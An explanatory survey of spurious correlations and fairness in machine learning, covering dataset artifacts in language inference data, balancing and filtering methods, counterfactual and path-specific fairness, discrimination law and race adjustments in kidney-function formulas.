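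A faint pattern that accompanies a dog's fur is arguably more relevant to the task than an artefact of how someone collected the pictures. Non-robust features meet the standard of generalisability on new photographs from the same source, but not when someone may tamper with the input. They fail the standard of human-likeness, although *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use them if they could see them. If the only objection is that human eyes are too weak to see these features, the same objection would apply to using a microscope. Whether they cause harm depends on what an attacker could gain.

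When Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from the training images, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures. They concluded that a model will match people's judgment of which changes are small only if its developers build that judgment into the training.

The standards divide differently over texture, because people can see it but rely on it less than shape. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that convolutional networks (a common design for image models) trained on ImageNet favoured texture, such as an animal's fur or skin, over shape. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* argues that a rule using texture alone fails to capture object recognition as human vision performs it. Texture does meet the relevance standard, though, since an elephant's skin is as much a part of the elephant as its outline is. Whether texture generalises depends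 on which images the model will be given, since most photographs show texture but the hand-drawn sketches that some researchers use as a test largely lack it. Geirhos and colleagues also found that a stronger preference for shape improved accuracy and robustness, which is a reason to want that preference whether or not it resembles human vision. The 2019 finding concerned networks of one design and one training set, so it may not hold for later vision models.

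### Does this make the choice arbitrary?

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what a developer or user wants. The chest tube fits this view because it is a good feature for finding treated patients in an archive but a bad one for finding untreated patients in an emergency department, though the X-rays may be the same.

One objection to judging features by intent is that it makes spuriousness arbitrary. A company could declare the hospital's marks on an X-ray acceptable because they raise its model's test score, and nobody could say the company was mistaken.

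People choose a system's purpose, but whether a feature serves that purpose is often a matter of fact. If the company says that its system will detect pneumonia at hospitals across the country, it cannot also decide whether the marks will help there. The Indiana images are evidence that they will not.

Some correlations are spurious for almost any purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, from those that arise when someone collects the data. If one photographer took all the waterbird pictures and signed them, the signature would predict the label only in that dataset, and probably no use of a bird classifier would justify relying on it. People are more likely to disagree about whether a model is meant to use correlations that exist in the world.

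The reply is weaker when the stated purpose is vague. Developers usually give a model images and labels without specifying what makes a bird a waterbird, and if the stated purpose is only "real-world use", a company could choose the hospitals after seeing the results. Naming the hospitals, the patients and the acceptable errors before testing leaves much less room to do this. But a precise purpose can still be a bad one, and the people the system affects may reject it even if the model fulfills it perfectly.

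### Who should choose?

Developers often make these choices by default, because they own the model and the data. Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, proposed giving other people a formal role. Journalists, activists, expert witnesses, ethics teams and affected individuals would each collect a stress test, made up of real examples that represent their concerns, and set a score that the model must reach. The model would count as fair only with respect to a given collection of tests, and only if it passed them all. People assessing a claim of fairness would then ask which examples it was based on and who collected them.

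One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They imagine a version that learns, from records in Broward County, Florida, a link between postcode and reoffending that might be reversed in Idaho. A defendant's lawyer in Idaho could submit local cases as a test. Someone else could submit a test with better labels, because records of new arrests are an imperfect substitute for records of new crimes. A test may even consist of a single example, if one mistake on it would make the system unacceptable, because an average over many examples would hide that mistake.

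The proposal includes protections against cheating. Developers may not train on the tests, and some groups can keep their examples secret and report only a pass or a fail. The provider would sign each prediction with a cryptographic key derived from the model's parameters, so that it could not replace the model after a complaint and deny what the old one had done. A dishonest provider could still sign with one model's key while using another, so Lopez-Paz and colleagues suggest that independent experts repeat the process under oath.

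Different groups may set tests that no model can pass at the same time. Suppose two groups submit the same cases with yes-or-no labels but disagree about a share d of them. On each disputed case the model can satisfy only one group, so its two accuracies add up to at most 2 − d. If the groups disagree about 30% of the cases and both demand 90% accuracy, the accuracies must total at least 1.8 but can reach only 1.7. Lopez-Paz and colleagues do not combine the results into a single score because that would hide which groups' tests the model failed. They leave such conflicts to discussion between the groups, but a court or a hospital still has to decide whether to use the system, and the proposal gives no rule for doing so.

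Taking part also requires access and resources. A rejected loan applicant usually cannot query the bank's model, and Lopez-Paz and colleagues think legislation may be needed to provide access. They did not try the scheme on a working system, so it is unknown how well it would resist fabricated tests or pressure from the provider.

Stress tests also examine only a model's answers. They can cover many concerns about generalisation and unequal errors, but someone who objects to using a feature such as race, however accurate the answers, needs a different kind of check. Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to be right for the wrong reasons as it passes more tests of more kinds. That depends on the tests including cases where the wrong reason gives a wrong answer, and the groups will have such cases only if they already suspect the feature or include them by chance.

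## Should a model ignore every simple feature, or keep some as defaults?

Nobody can judge every word in a vocabulary separately, so *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposed a general rule for language tasks: no single word should carry any information about the label. The paper calls a task a competency problem if p(y | x_i), the distribution of labels among examples that contain feature x_i, is uniform for every simple feature. Each label would then apply to half of the examples containing any given word in a two-label task, or to a third in natural language inference, which has three labels.

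Their reason is that context can change what any word contributes. "Amazing" mostly appears in favourable film reviews, but a reviewer can also write "not amazing" or use the word sarcastically, so a competent reader works out the sentiment from how the words combine. Gardner and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately should use the word. Their rule is for people who want to build or test a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment, and it is a strict version of the relevance standard for that purpose.

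The rule has exceptions even in Gardner and colleagues' own data. They studied whether a phrase belongs to a verb ("ate spaghetti with forks") or to a noun ("ate spaghetti with meatballs"), and treated each pair of verb and preposition as a simple feature. Some pairs almost determined the answer. They did not count "have" with "of" as an artifact, because in modern English "of" hardly ever attaches to "have". That correlation reflects grammar, and a competent speaker would rely on it.

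### Why larger datasets reveal more artifacts

Gardner and colleagues model biased data collection as a process of rejection. A writer draws an example from an unbiased source with two equally common labels. If the example contains a certain word and has the negative label, the writer rejects it with probability r and draws again. Let f be the share of unbiased examples that contain the word. The writer can get a positive example with the word on the first draw, with probability f/2, or after a rejection, which has probability fr/2. Therefore

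p(positive, word) = f/2 + (fr/2) · p(positive, word) = f / (2 − fr).

The same reasoning for examples with the word and either label gives

p(word) = f/2 + f(1 − r)/2 + (fr/2) · p(word) = f(2 − r) / (2 − fr).

Dividing the first result by the second gives p(positive | word) = 1/(2 − r).

If r = 0.2, for example, 1,000 drafts containing the word include 500 positive and 500 negative ones. The writer keeps all the positive drafts and 400 of the negative ones, so the positive share is 500/900, or 0.556. Collecting more data in the same way leaves this share where it is but makes it easier to detect. The test statistic is

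z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the share without bias and n the number of times the word occurs. Here z = 0.111√n. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once, and keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 1% requires a z of about 5. The word reaches that threshold after about 2,000 occurrences. With 200 occurrences its z would be only 1.6, and the same bias would go unnoticed.

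The paper misprints the variance of p̂. The binomial value is (1 − r)/((2 − r)²n), but the printed formula squares the whole fraction before dividing by n. For r = 0.2 and 2,025 occurrences, the correct standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points and the printed formula gives half that. The error doesn't affect the test because the test uses the variance for unbiased data.

In the SNLI inference dataset, the test flagged many more words than earlier methods, which had looked mainly for strong associations. The words with the highest z were "for" and "to" for the neutral label and "there" for entailment, all common words with slight biases. "Nobody" is an extreme case. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, counted 2,368 training examples containing it that were labeled contradiction and 13 that had other labels.

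Gardner and colleagues tested whether models learn these associations by giving a network fine-tuned on SNLI one word as its whole input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher on the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a different network fine-tuned on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference was 2.2 points. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the words may have less influence within a full sentence.

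### Editing and filtering the data

Researchers have tried to remove such associations by making small edits to existing examples and relabelling the results. Gardner and colleagues worked out when this succeeds, under strong independence assumptions. If the original data are biased, the edited examples are balanced for a word only if the edits change the label exactly half the time, or if every edited example that contains the word gained it in the edit, which is impractical. If every edit changes the label but leaves the word in place, the bias reverses, and the word's association becomes (1 − r)/(2 − r), which is 0.444 for r = 0.2.

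Two existing sets of edits fit this analysis. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, each about a paragraph, the edits changed the answer 43% of the time for the median word, and almost all the words in the edited questions passed the test. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many biased words as the originals.

Adversarial filtering instead deletes the examples that are too easy for a model, so nobody has to name the unwanted features in advance. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) studies a version called AFLite. AFLite trains a language model on a small sample of the data, sets that sample aside, and uses the model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers. It then splits these examples at random many times, each time training a simple linear classifier on one part and testing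 it on the other. An example's predictability score is the share of its tests in which the classifier labels it correctly. AFLite deletes the most predictable examples, then repeats the splitting and scoring until few easy ones remain or the dataset reaches a chosen size.

The table shows what happened when Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, using RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT.

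| | Full SNLI | Random sample | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 550,000 | 92,000 | 92,000 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa's score fell partly because its own features determined which examples to delete. When an older model supplied the features, RoBERTa scored 78.9%. People also did worse on the filtered set, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove examples that are genuinely easy. Since the human score comes from the annotators' own labels, the filtered set probably also contains a larger share of examples on which people disagree.

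Tests from outside SNLI are better evidence that filtering helps. A milder filter that kept 182,000 examples raised accuracy from 28.2% to 46.3% on a part of the HANS test where the hypothesis repeats a run of words from the premise but does not follow from it. A random sample of the same size gave only 19.6%. On questions that require world knowledge, however, the random sample did better than the filtered data, 56.4% to 53.9%.

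### Balancing too little and too much

Editing, filtering and reweighting are all meant to make a dataset more balanced. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) used two toy datasets to argue that this goal is mistaken in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. The first dataset contains four reviews.

| Training review | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
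| not bad | positive |

Balancing single words does not remove every shortcut. Each word in the dataset appears once with each label, which meets Gardner and colleagues' condition, but a model could still fit the dataset by memorising the four pairs instead of learning what the words mean. Such a model would call "not very good" positive, because it contains "very good", and would have to guess about "good" alone.

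The other dataset defines the exclusive-or function for two digits. Schwartz and Stanovsky balanced the pairs of digits by adding four examples with an extra symbol and the opposite label.

| Original input | Label | Added input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | * 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | * 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | * 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | * 1 1 | 1 |

They conclude that no model could learn the function from the balanced data, which is true of a model that sees only the two digits. But a model that also sees the asterisk can learn that the asterisk reverses the answer, much as "not" does, and would then get all eight examples right. Balancing the pairs has moved the information into combinations of three. Balancing removes the information only when it covers combinations as long as the longest input, because each complete input then appears equally often with every label.

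Gardner and colleagues wanted to balance only simple features, and conceded that the choice of what counts as simple is somewhat arbitrary. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove the shortcuts and keep the meaning. Such an amount is hard to find because a phrase like "not bad" is both a word pair that a model could memorise as a shortcut and a phrase whose meaning it should learn.

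Serrano and colleagues tested balancing on real data. They weighted the training examples so that thousands of words would be spread as evenly as possible over the labels. For single words, the table gives the average distance from an even spread. For a random sample of 200 word pairs, it gives the average distance from the dataset's overall label shares. QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP asks whether two questions are duplicates.

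| Dataset | Single words, before and after | Word pairs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 |

Reweighting made single words more balanced in all three datasets but word pairs less balanced. In a fourth dataset, MultiNLI, single words had little bias to begin with, and reweighting increased it. Models trained on the reweighted SNLI and QQP were still more accurate on examples where a word had its usual label (p < 0.0001). The p-values were generally higher than before reweighting, but they don't measure how much bias remained.

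The word pairs may have carried the old associations into the models. Serrano and colleagues also suggest that the unusual examples are too few and too similar. If "nobody" were the only word to balance, each of its 13 unusual examples would have to count about 364 times as much as each of its 2,368 usual ones, and this weighting could not make the 13 examples more varied.

Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race in which developers filter datasets more aggressively and larger models soon solve them. The best scores rose from 59% to 86% on SWAG, and from 47% to 93% on its successor, HellaSwag. They attribute these gains to models finding subtler correlations, but the scores alone don't establish that, because they would also rise if the models had become better at the task.

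### Guessing, abstaining or asking

Schwartz and Stanovsky would object to balancing even if it worked perfectly. People leave most of what they mean unsaid, so listeners have to assume the most likely context. Someone who asks "Who is the US president?" usually means the current one, but the answer is different if they are asking about the first season of *The West Wing*. Similarly, people are usually, but not always, happy to receive a gift. If training data paired gifts with happiness and unhappiness equally often, a model could not learn this default.

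Gardner and colleagues could reply that a dataset can balance "gift" overall and still show that people like gifts they wanted. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge this, but point out that the context is often missing. They say that falling back on the default is often right in that case, yet they also recommend that models abstain or ask the user when uncertain. They don't say how a model should tell the two situations apart.

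One way to decide is to weigh wrong answers against clarifying questions. Suppose a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a clarifying question, and the question always leads to the right answer. The question is then the better choice whenever the default has less than a 90% chance of being right. Applying this rule requires an estimate of how reliable the default is. Balancing removes that information, so a model that had learned only even odds would respond to every gift with a question.

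The rule fails if the training data misrepresent how reliable the default is. In SNLI, 99.5% of the examples containing "nobody" are labeled as contradictions, so a model that trusted this figure would answer without asking. Schwartz and Stanovsky found similar overconfidence when they gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The writer could have been pleased or disappointed, but the classifier answered "positive" with 99.99% confidence. Three explanation methods each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three words that most influenced the output. One sentence cannot show how common the problem is, but it shows that the option to abstain would not have been enough for this classifier. It would also have needed training examples where the correct answer is that the text does not say.

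Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes. They do not want a model to guess a person's profession from their gender by default, even where the statistics are accurate.

### Informative words and words that matter

Both sides describe the data by how often words and labels occur together. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, separated this from whether changing a word would change the label. A feature is informative if knowing its value changes the odds of the label. The label is counterfactually invariant to the feature if replacing the feature in a given example would not change the label.

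He used a toy grammar for reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, and α, between −1 and 1, measures the strength of this tendency. If half the reviews are about each food, the chance that a pizza review is positive is (1 + α)/2, or 80% for α = 0.6. The word "pizza" therefore helps predict sentiment, but replacing it with "sushi" in a particular review would not change that review's sentiment. The correlation could easily reverse among reviewers who prefer sushi.

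Replacing the adjective "delicious" with "greasy", by contrast, does change the sentiment. If reviewers negate the adjective in 10% of positive and negative reviews alike, and the two kinds are equally common, a favourable adjective indicates a positive review 90% of the time. If they negated it in half of the reviews of each kind, the adjective would not be informative on its own, but it would matter just as much to the meaning of each review.

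Whether a word is informative therefore doesn't determine whether it matters to the label. Eisenstein recommends removing a correlation only when the feature is informative and changing it would not change the label. In his grammar, at least one word is informative unless α is zero and negation is perfectly balanced, and a larger grammar would need more such coincidences to have no informative words. Gardner and colleagues' condition would then almost never hold in ordinary text, even when the writers had no bias in any usual sense. Identifying the features that do not affect the label requires knowledge of the task, for example that the actors' names should not affect the sentiment of a film review.

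### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, applied a similar distinction to features that researchers had been trying to remove. They borrow two quantities from the study of causation. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an example would lose its label y if the feature x were replaced by something else that fits. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature would give the label y to an example that lacks both. Writing Y(x) for the label an example would have with the feature, and Y(not x) for its label without it,

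PN = P(Y(not x) ≠ y | x present, label is y),

PS = P(Y(x) = y | x absent, label is not y).

Take the word "not", the label "contradiction" and the premise "A dog is running through a field". Suppose there are only three hypotheses, all equally common.

| Hypothesis | Label | After swapping "not" and "now" | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog is not outside | contradiction | The dog is now outside | entailment |
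| The dog is now outside | entailment | The dog is not outside | contradiction |
| The dog is now hungry | neutral | The dog is not hungry | neutral |

Removing "not" from the only contradiction that contains it changes the label, so PN = 1. Adding "not" to the two other cases produces a contradiction in one of them, so PS = 1/2. The word is therefore necessary here but not sufficient. PN can be lower in other examples. In one that Joshi and colleagues mention, the premise describes a happy woman, and in the hypothesis she "angrily remarked 'This will not work!'", which would contradict the premise even without "not".

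Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, where PS is its probability of sufficiency. By this definition nearly every word is somewhat spurious, as Gardner and colleagues hold, but that doesn't mean a model should ignore them all. A director's name in a film review has a low PS and a low probability of necessity (PN), so a model should ignore it. It should use "not" together with the words around it. Joshi and colleagues estimated PN by having a language model replace features in 20 examples and relabelling the results themselves. They got 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for punctuation. The sample is small, and they did not estimate PS.

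Their experiments compared word overlap with an irrelevant feature, a pair of exclamation marks that they inserted into MultiNLI so that it usually appeared with the neutral label. For each feature, they split the examples into two groups, balanced the labels within each group, trained models on one group and tested them on the other. Models did about equally well with and without the exclamation marks. Models trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in training. Recognising an entailment between sentences that share few words may require knowledge that models do not learn from high-overlap examples.

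Joshi and colleagues also removed each feature from the network's internal representation by repeatedly deleting the directions from which a linear classifier could detect it. Removing the exclamation marks had little effect on accuracy. Removing word overlap caused a large drop in accuracy on examples with high overlap and no entailment, which it was supposed to help. Milder debiasing methods, which change the training data or the loss, left overlap about as easy to detect in the representation as before, or easier. Finding a feature inside a model does not show that the model misuses it, since a model that understands "not good" has to represent "not" somehow.

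The exclamation marks in this comparison were artificial and always looked the same, while overlap takes many forms, so overlap may be harder to remove for reasons other than the task's need for it. Scores also depend on the test used. On examples with high overlap and no entailment, RoBERTa scored 56.2% on HANS but 93.6% on MultiNLI. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as certain passives, so unfamiliar grammar, rather than reliance on overlap, may partly explain the low scores on HANS.

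### After the large training sets

Schwartz and Stanovsky suggested giving up large task-specific training sets and using general language models with a few examples or none. Developers have largely done so, and this change in practice, rather than an experiment, made the dispute over balanced training sets less pressing. A general model learns mainly from text that nobody collected for a particular task. In that text, favourable reviews contain "amazing" more often than unfavourable ones, and a model predicts the next word better if it learns this.

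General training does not guarantee that a model will use its defaults well. Schwartz and Stanovsky warned that models may pick up spurious correlations from general text or from the few examples a user supplies. Serrano and colleagues found that on QNLI, networks trained from scratch were clearly biased towards the usual labels, while the evidence for bias in RoBERTa, which had learned from general text first, was weak. On SNLI and QQP, RoBERTa was clearly biased too.

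Researchers still study the old datasets. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every SNLI example containing the word pair "nobody is" is labeled a contradiction. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a training method that gives less weight to SNLI examples with strong artifacts.

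Gardner and colleagues' rule is easier to defend for tests than for training data. A test with balanced words prevents a model from scoring well by relying on single-word associations, but the model can still use "people like gifts" as a default. To measure whether it uses that default sensibly, a test would also need stories in which someone gets an unwanted gift, stories that leave the person's reaction open, and a scoring rule that sometimes gives credit for asking for more information.

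## When should a model ignore a correlation that is true?

People may want a model to ignore a true correlation when using it would make someone's treatment depend on race, sex or another attribute that they believe should not affect it. Researchers call these protected attributes. One example is the link between gender and profession, which Schwartz and Stanovsky did not want models to use as a default. Such a correlation can be stable and useful for prediction, so the objection is that using it can harm people.

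People who agree to ignore an attribute still have to decide what ignoring it means. Sex can affect a hiring decision directly, through a manager's prejudice, or indirectly, through an applicant's test scores or work history. People disagree mostly about the indirect effects.

### Why deleting the attribute fails

The simplest approach is to leave the attribute out of the model's input. This often fails because other features are correlated with it. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives the example of a candidate's hobby, which often indicates gender. If past employers preferred men, a model trained on their decisions can favour typically male hobbies even when gender is not in its input.

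Leaving the attribute out can even create unfairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, imagine a car insurer that cannot observe how aggressively people drive. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a linear version,

X = αA + βU and Y = γU,

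where X is a driver's preference for red, A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, U is aggressiveness and Y is the accident rate.

Suppose α, β and γ are all 1, half the drivers belong to the group, and U has a variance of 1. If the insurer predicts accidents from X alone, the best weight on X is βγv_U / (α²v_A + β²v_U), where v_U and v_A are the variances of U and A. The weight is 1/1.25, or 0.8, so members of the group get a prediction 0.8 higher than equally aggressive drivers outside it. If the insurer also uses race, the best formula is X − A, which equals U, and the difference disappears.

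Adding race helps here only because race has no effect on accidents. If discrimination also affected the outcome directly, so that Y = γU + ηA, a model trained on both features would reproduce the term ηA.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed a definition that covers both situations. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if its distribution would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different:

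P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every y and every other possible value a′. Here U stands for background factors that the attribute does not affect, and A←a′ means setting the attribute to a′ in a causal model.

To check the condition, a researcher infers the person's U from their recorded features, changes A, and recalculates the other features and the prediction. In the insurance example, a driver in the group who has X = 3 must have U = 2. Outside the group, the same driver would have X = 2. The prediction from 0.8X would fall from 2.4 to 1.6, while the prediction from X − A would stay at 2.

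The researchers applied the definition to a survey of 21,790 US law students. They predicted first-year grades from entrance-exam scores and earlier grades, both of which they believed race and sex had affected. One fair model used only the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. Another used the student's knowledge, a hidden quantity that it inferred.

| Model | Typical error (root mean square) |
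|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 |
| Race and sex deleted | 0.894 |
| Fair, using unexplained part of scores | 0.918 |
| Fair, using inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors were 5% and 6% larger than the full model's. When Kusner and colleagues simulated the same students with a different race, the full model's predictions shifted, and those of the model without race and sex shifted less. The simulation relied on their assumed causal model, so it could not reveal a mistake in that model. They accept that even experiments cannot fully test such a model, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

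Researchers disagree about how much the causal definition adds beyond demographic parity, a much simpler rule that requires only that predictions have the same distribution in every group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any algorithm that meets the counterfactual definition also meets demographic parity, and that any algorithm that meets demographic parity can be trivially changed to meet the counterfactual definition. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. In their original paper, Kusner and colleagues derived demographic parity for cases where the modeller can work out the background factors exactly from the recorded features, as in the insurance example, but said that it need not follow when the modeller can only estimate those factors.

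It is also unclear what it means for someone to have been of a different race. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) notes that a modeller must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge how close they are to the actual one. Kusner and colleagues treat a change of race as shorthand for many narrower changes, some of which researchers can make. For example, Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, cite experiments in which researchers sent out identical résumés under white-sounding and Black-sounding names. These experiments test how employers respond to perceived race, but not how race may have affected the applicant's life before the résumé.

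### Permitted and forbidden paths

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of the attribute, including some that many people accept. In a well-known set of 4,526 applications from the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, attribute the whole difference to women applying more often to departments with low admission rates. Sex affected admission through the choice of department, a path that they consider fair.

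*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) introduced two terms for features along such paths. A resolving variable, such as the choice of department, is one that the attribute affects in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A proxy, such as a name, is one that the attribute affects and that people think should not influence the decision. A sceptic would forbid every path from the attribute to the decision unless a resolving variable blocks it, while a more lenient person would allow every path that avoids the proxies.

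Deleting a proxy from a model's inputs does not remove its influence if the proxy affects other features. Suppose a feature is X = α_X·A + βP + noise, where P is the proxy, and a model predicts λ_P·P + λ_X·X. Changing P by one unit changes the prediction by λ_P + λ_X·β, so the modeller can cancel the proxy's influence by setting λ_P = −λ_X·β. As in the insurance example, the modeller has to keep the unwanted feature as an input to remove its effect.

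Path-specific fairness applies the same idea to whole causal paths. Consider a construction firm, adapted from an example of Nabi and Shpitser's, with invented numbers. On average, women score 10 points lower than men on a fitness test and have spent two more years away from work caring for children. The firm's managers have rated applicants by the formula

rating = 20 + test score − 4 × (years away) − 3 (if the applicant is a woman).

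Suppose people accept the effect of the test, because the job requires strength, but not the other two effects. Being a woman then lowers the rating by 10 points along the permitted path and by 2 × 4 + 3 = 11 points along the forbidden ones. The table shows how the ratings change for an average man, an average woman and one particular woman.

| | Average man | Average woman | One woman |
|---|---|---|---|
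| Test score | 60 | 50 | 65 |
| Years away from work | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Managers' rating | 76 | 55 | 66 |
| Rating without the forbidden effects | 76 | 66 | 77 |
| Rating without any effect of gender | 76 | 76 | 87 |

The modeller gets the 77 in the last column by subtracting two years from the woman's time away and removing the 3-point penalty. Her other two years still count against her, and her high test score still counts in her favour. Deleting the gender column would not remove the 8 points that women lose through time away or the managers' habit of penalising it.

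Chiappa and Gillam correct individual features in this way. Nabi and Shpitser instead limit the forbidden effect during training and then average over the features it passes through, which discards what those features show about each person. Both pairs used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and forbade the direct effect of sex and its effects through marital status. Chiappa and Gillam report that the averaging method was 72% accurate, compared with 82% for an unconstrained model. Their own method reached about 80%, compared with nearly 83% without the correction, but when they trained it for longer, its accuracy fell to 74%, about the same as a dummy classifier's.

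Nabi and Shpitser also predicted reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida. An unconstrained model was 67.8% accurate. Limiting the direct effect of race lowered accuracy to 66.4%, and removing race from the model lowered it more, to 64.0%.

### Who divides the paths?

These calculations don't show that the fitness test is acceptable. If the same people applied for accounting jobs, where strength doesn't matter, the path through the test would be forbidden too, and the woman in the last column would get 87. Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue". Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes labelling variables as a matter of "deliberate judgment calls".

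People can disagree about these judgments even when they agree on the causes. Kusner and colleagues accept the lower admission rate for women at Berkeley because applicants chose their departments. Someone who thinks upbringing steered women away from certain subjects could still consider the lower rate unfair. In the reoffending study, Nabi and Shpitser assumed for illustration that using prior convictions was fair. An example from Kusner and colleagues suggests a reason to doubt that assumption, since neighbourhoods with more police can have more arrests even if their residents break the law no more often.

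The causes may be uncertain. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no criterion based only on recorded data can determine in general whether the best predictor discriminates along an unresolved path. Two different causal graphs can produce the same data, and the predictor may discriminate in only one of them. Lin and colleagues' two processes for shape and colour posed the same kind of problem.

*Causal Humility* (2026) applied three algorithms that infer causal graphs from data (PC, GES and FCI) to the census data. PC found several directed paths from sex to salary, while FCI left most of the relationships it examined unresolved. No path from a protected attribute to salary appeared consistently in all three graphs. A modeller who relied on one algorithm could therefore report an effect that another would leave unresolved.

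A more general objection is that rules about paths can hurt the people they are meant to help. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler et al., 2022) considers a college that values both graduation and diversity. It proves that the usual causal definitions of fairness almost always lead to a policy that produces fewer graduates and less diversity than the college could achieve by pursuing both directly. Under one prominent definition, the college would have to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

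This is a serious problem for anyone who judges admissions by their results. It matters less to someone who thinks treating applicants differently by race is wrong whatever the results, because the better-performing policy may do that.

### What the law requires

The law partly determines which true correlations a model should ignore. Nabi and Shpitser quote a US appeals court's test from 1996, under which the question is whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". They equate this with the direct effect of the attribute. In the construction example, the test would cover the 3-point penalty but not the 8 points lost through time away from work.

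US employment law also covers indirect effects. A 1991 statute confirmed that an employer may not use a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group unless the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but his order cannot repeal the statute. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar exception by keeping the causal paths that pass through a business necessity. Its method is designed for attributes such as age, which have too many pairs of values to compare practically.

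The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has treated a ratio below 80% between groups' selection rates as a warning sign. Berkeley's ratio was 30.4/45.5, or 67%, so the same figures in hiring would have raised suspicion, even though the choice of department explained the gap. Nabi and Shpitser note that the 80% rule is a guideline, not a legal test.

European Union law likewise distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and allows employers to justify indirect discrimination if the practice that causes it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. EU law also forbids the use of some accurate correlations. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that, from December 2012, insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums because of their sex, even where the sexes differed in risk.

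### Race in medical formulas

In medicine, ignoring a true correlation can harm the patients it is meant to protect. Doctors estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a race adjustment that raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%. Proponents of the adjustment had noticed that Black Americans had higher creatinine levels on average and attributed this to greater muscle mass.

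The adjustment could delay diagnosis and access to transplants. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would have received a reported value of about 21. In the United States, patients can generally begin to accumulate waiting time for a kidney once the estimate falls to 20, so the adjustment alone could prevent this patient from starting to accumulate it. Even if the average difference in creatinine is real, race is weak evidence of how much muscle a particular patient has.

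In 2021, a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a new formula that estimates kidney function without using race. The study that introduced it compared estimates from both the old and new formulas with direct measurements. The old formula overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 millilitres per minute, adjusted to a standard body size, in Black participants and by 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others.

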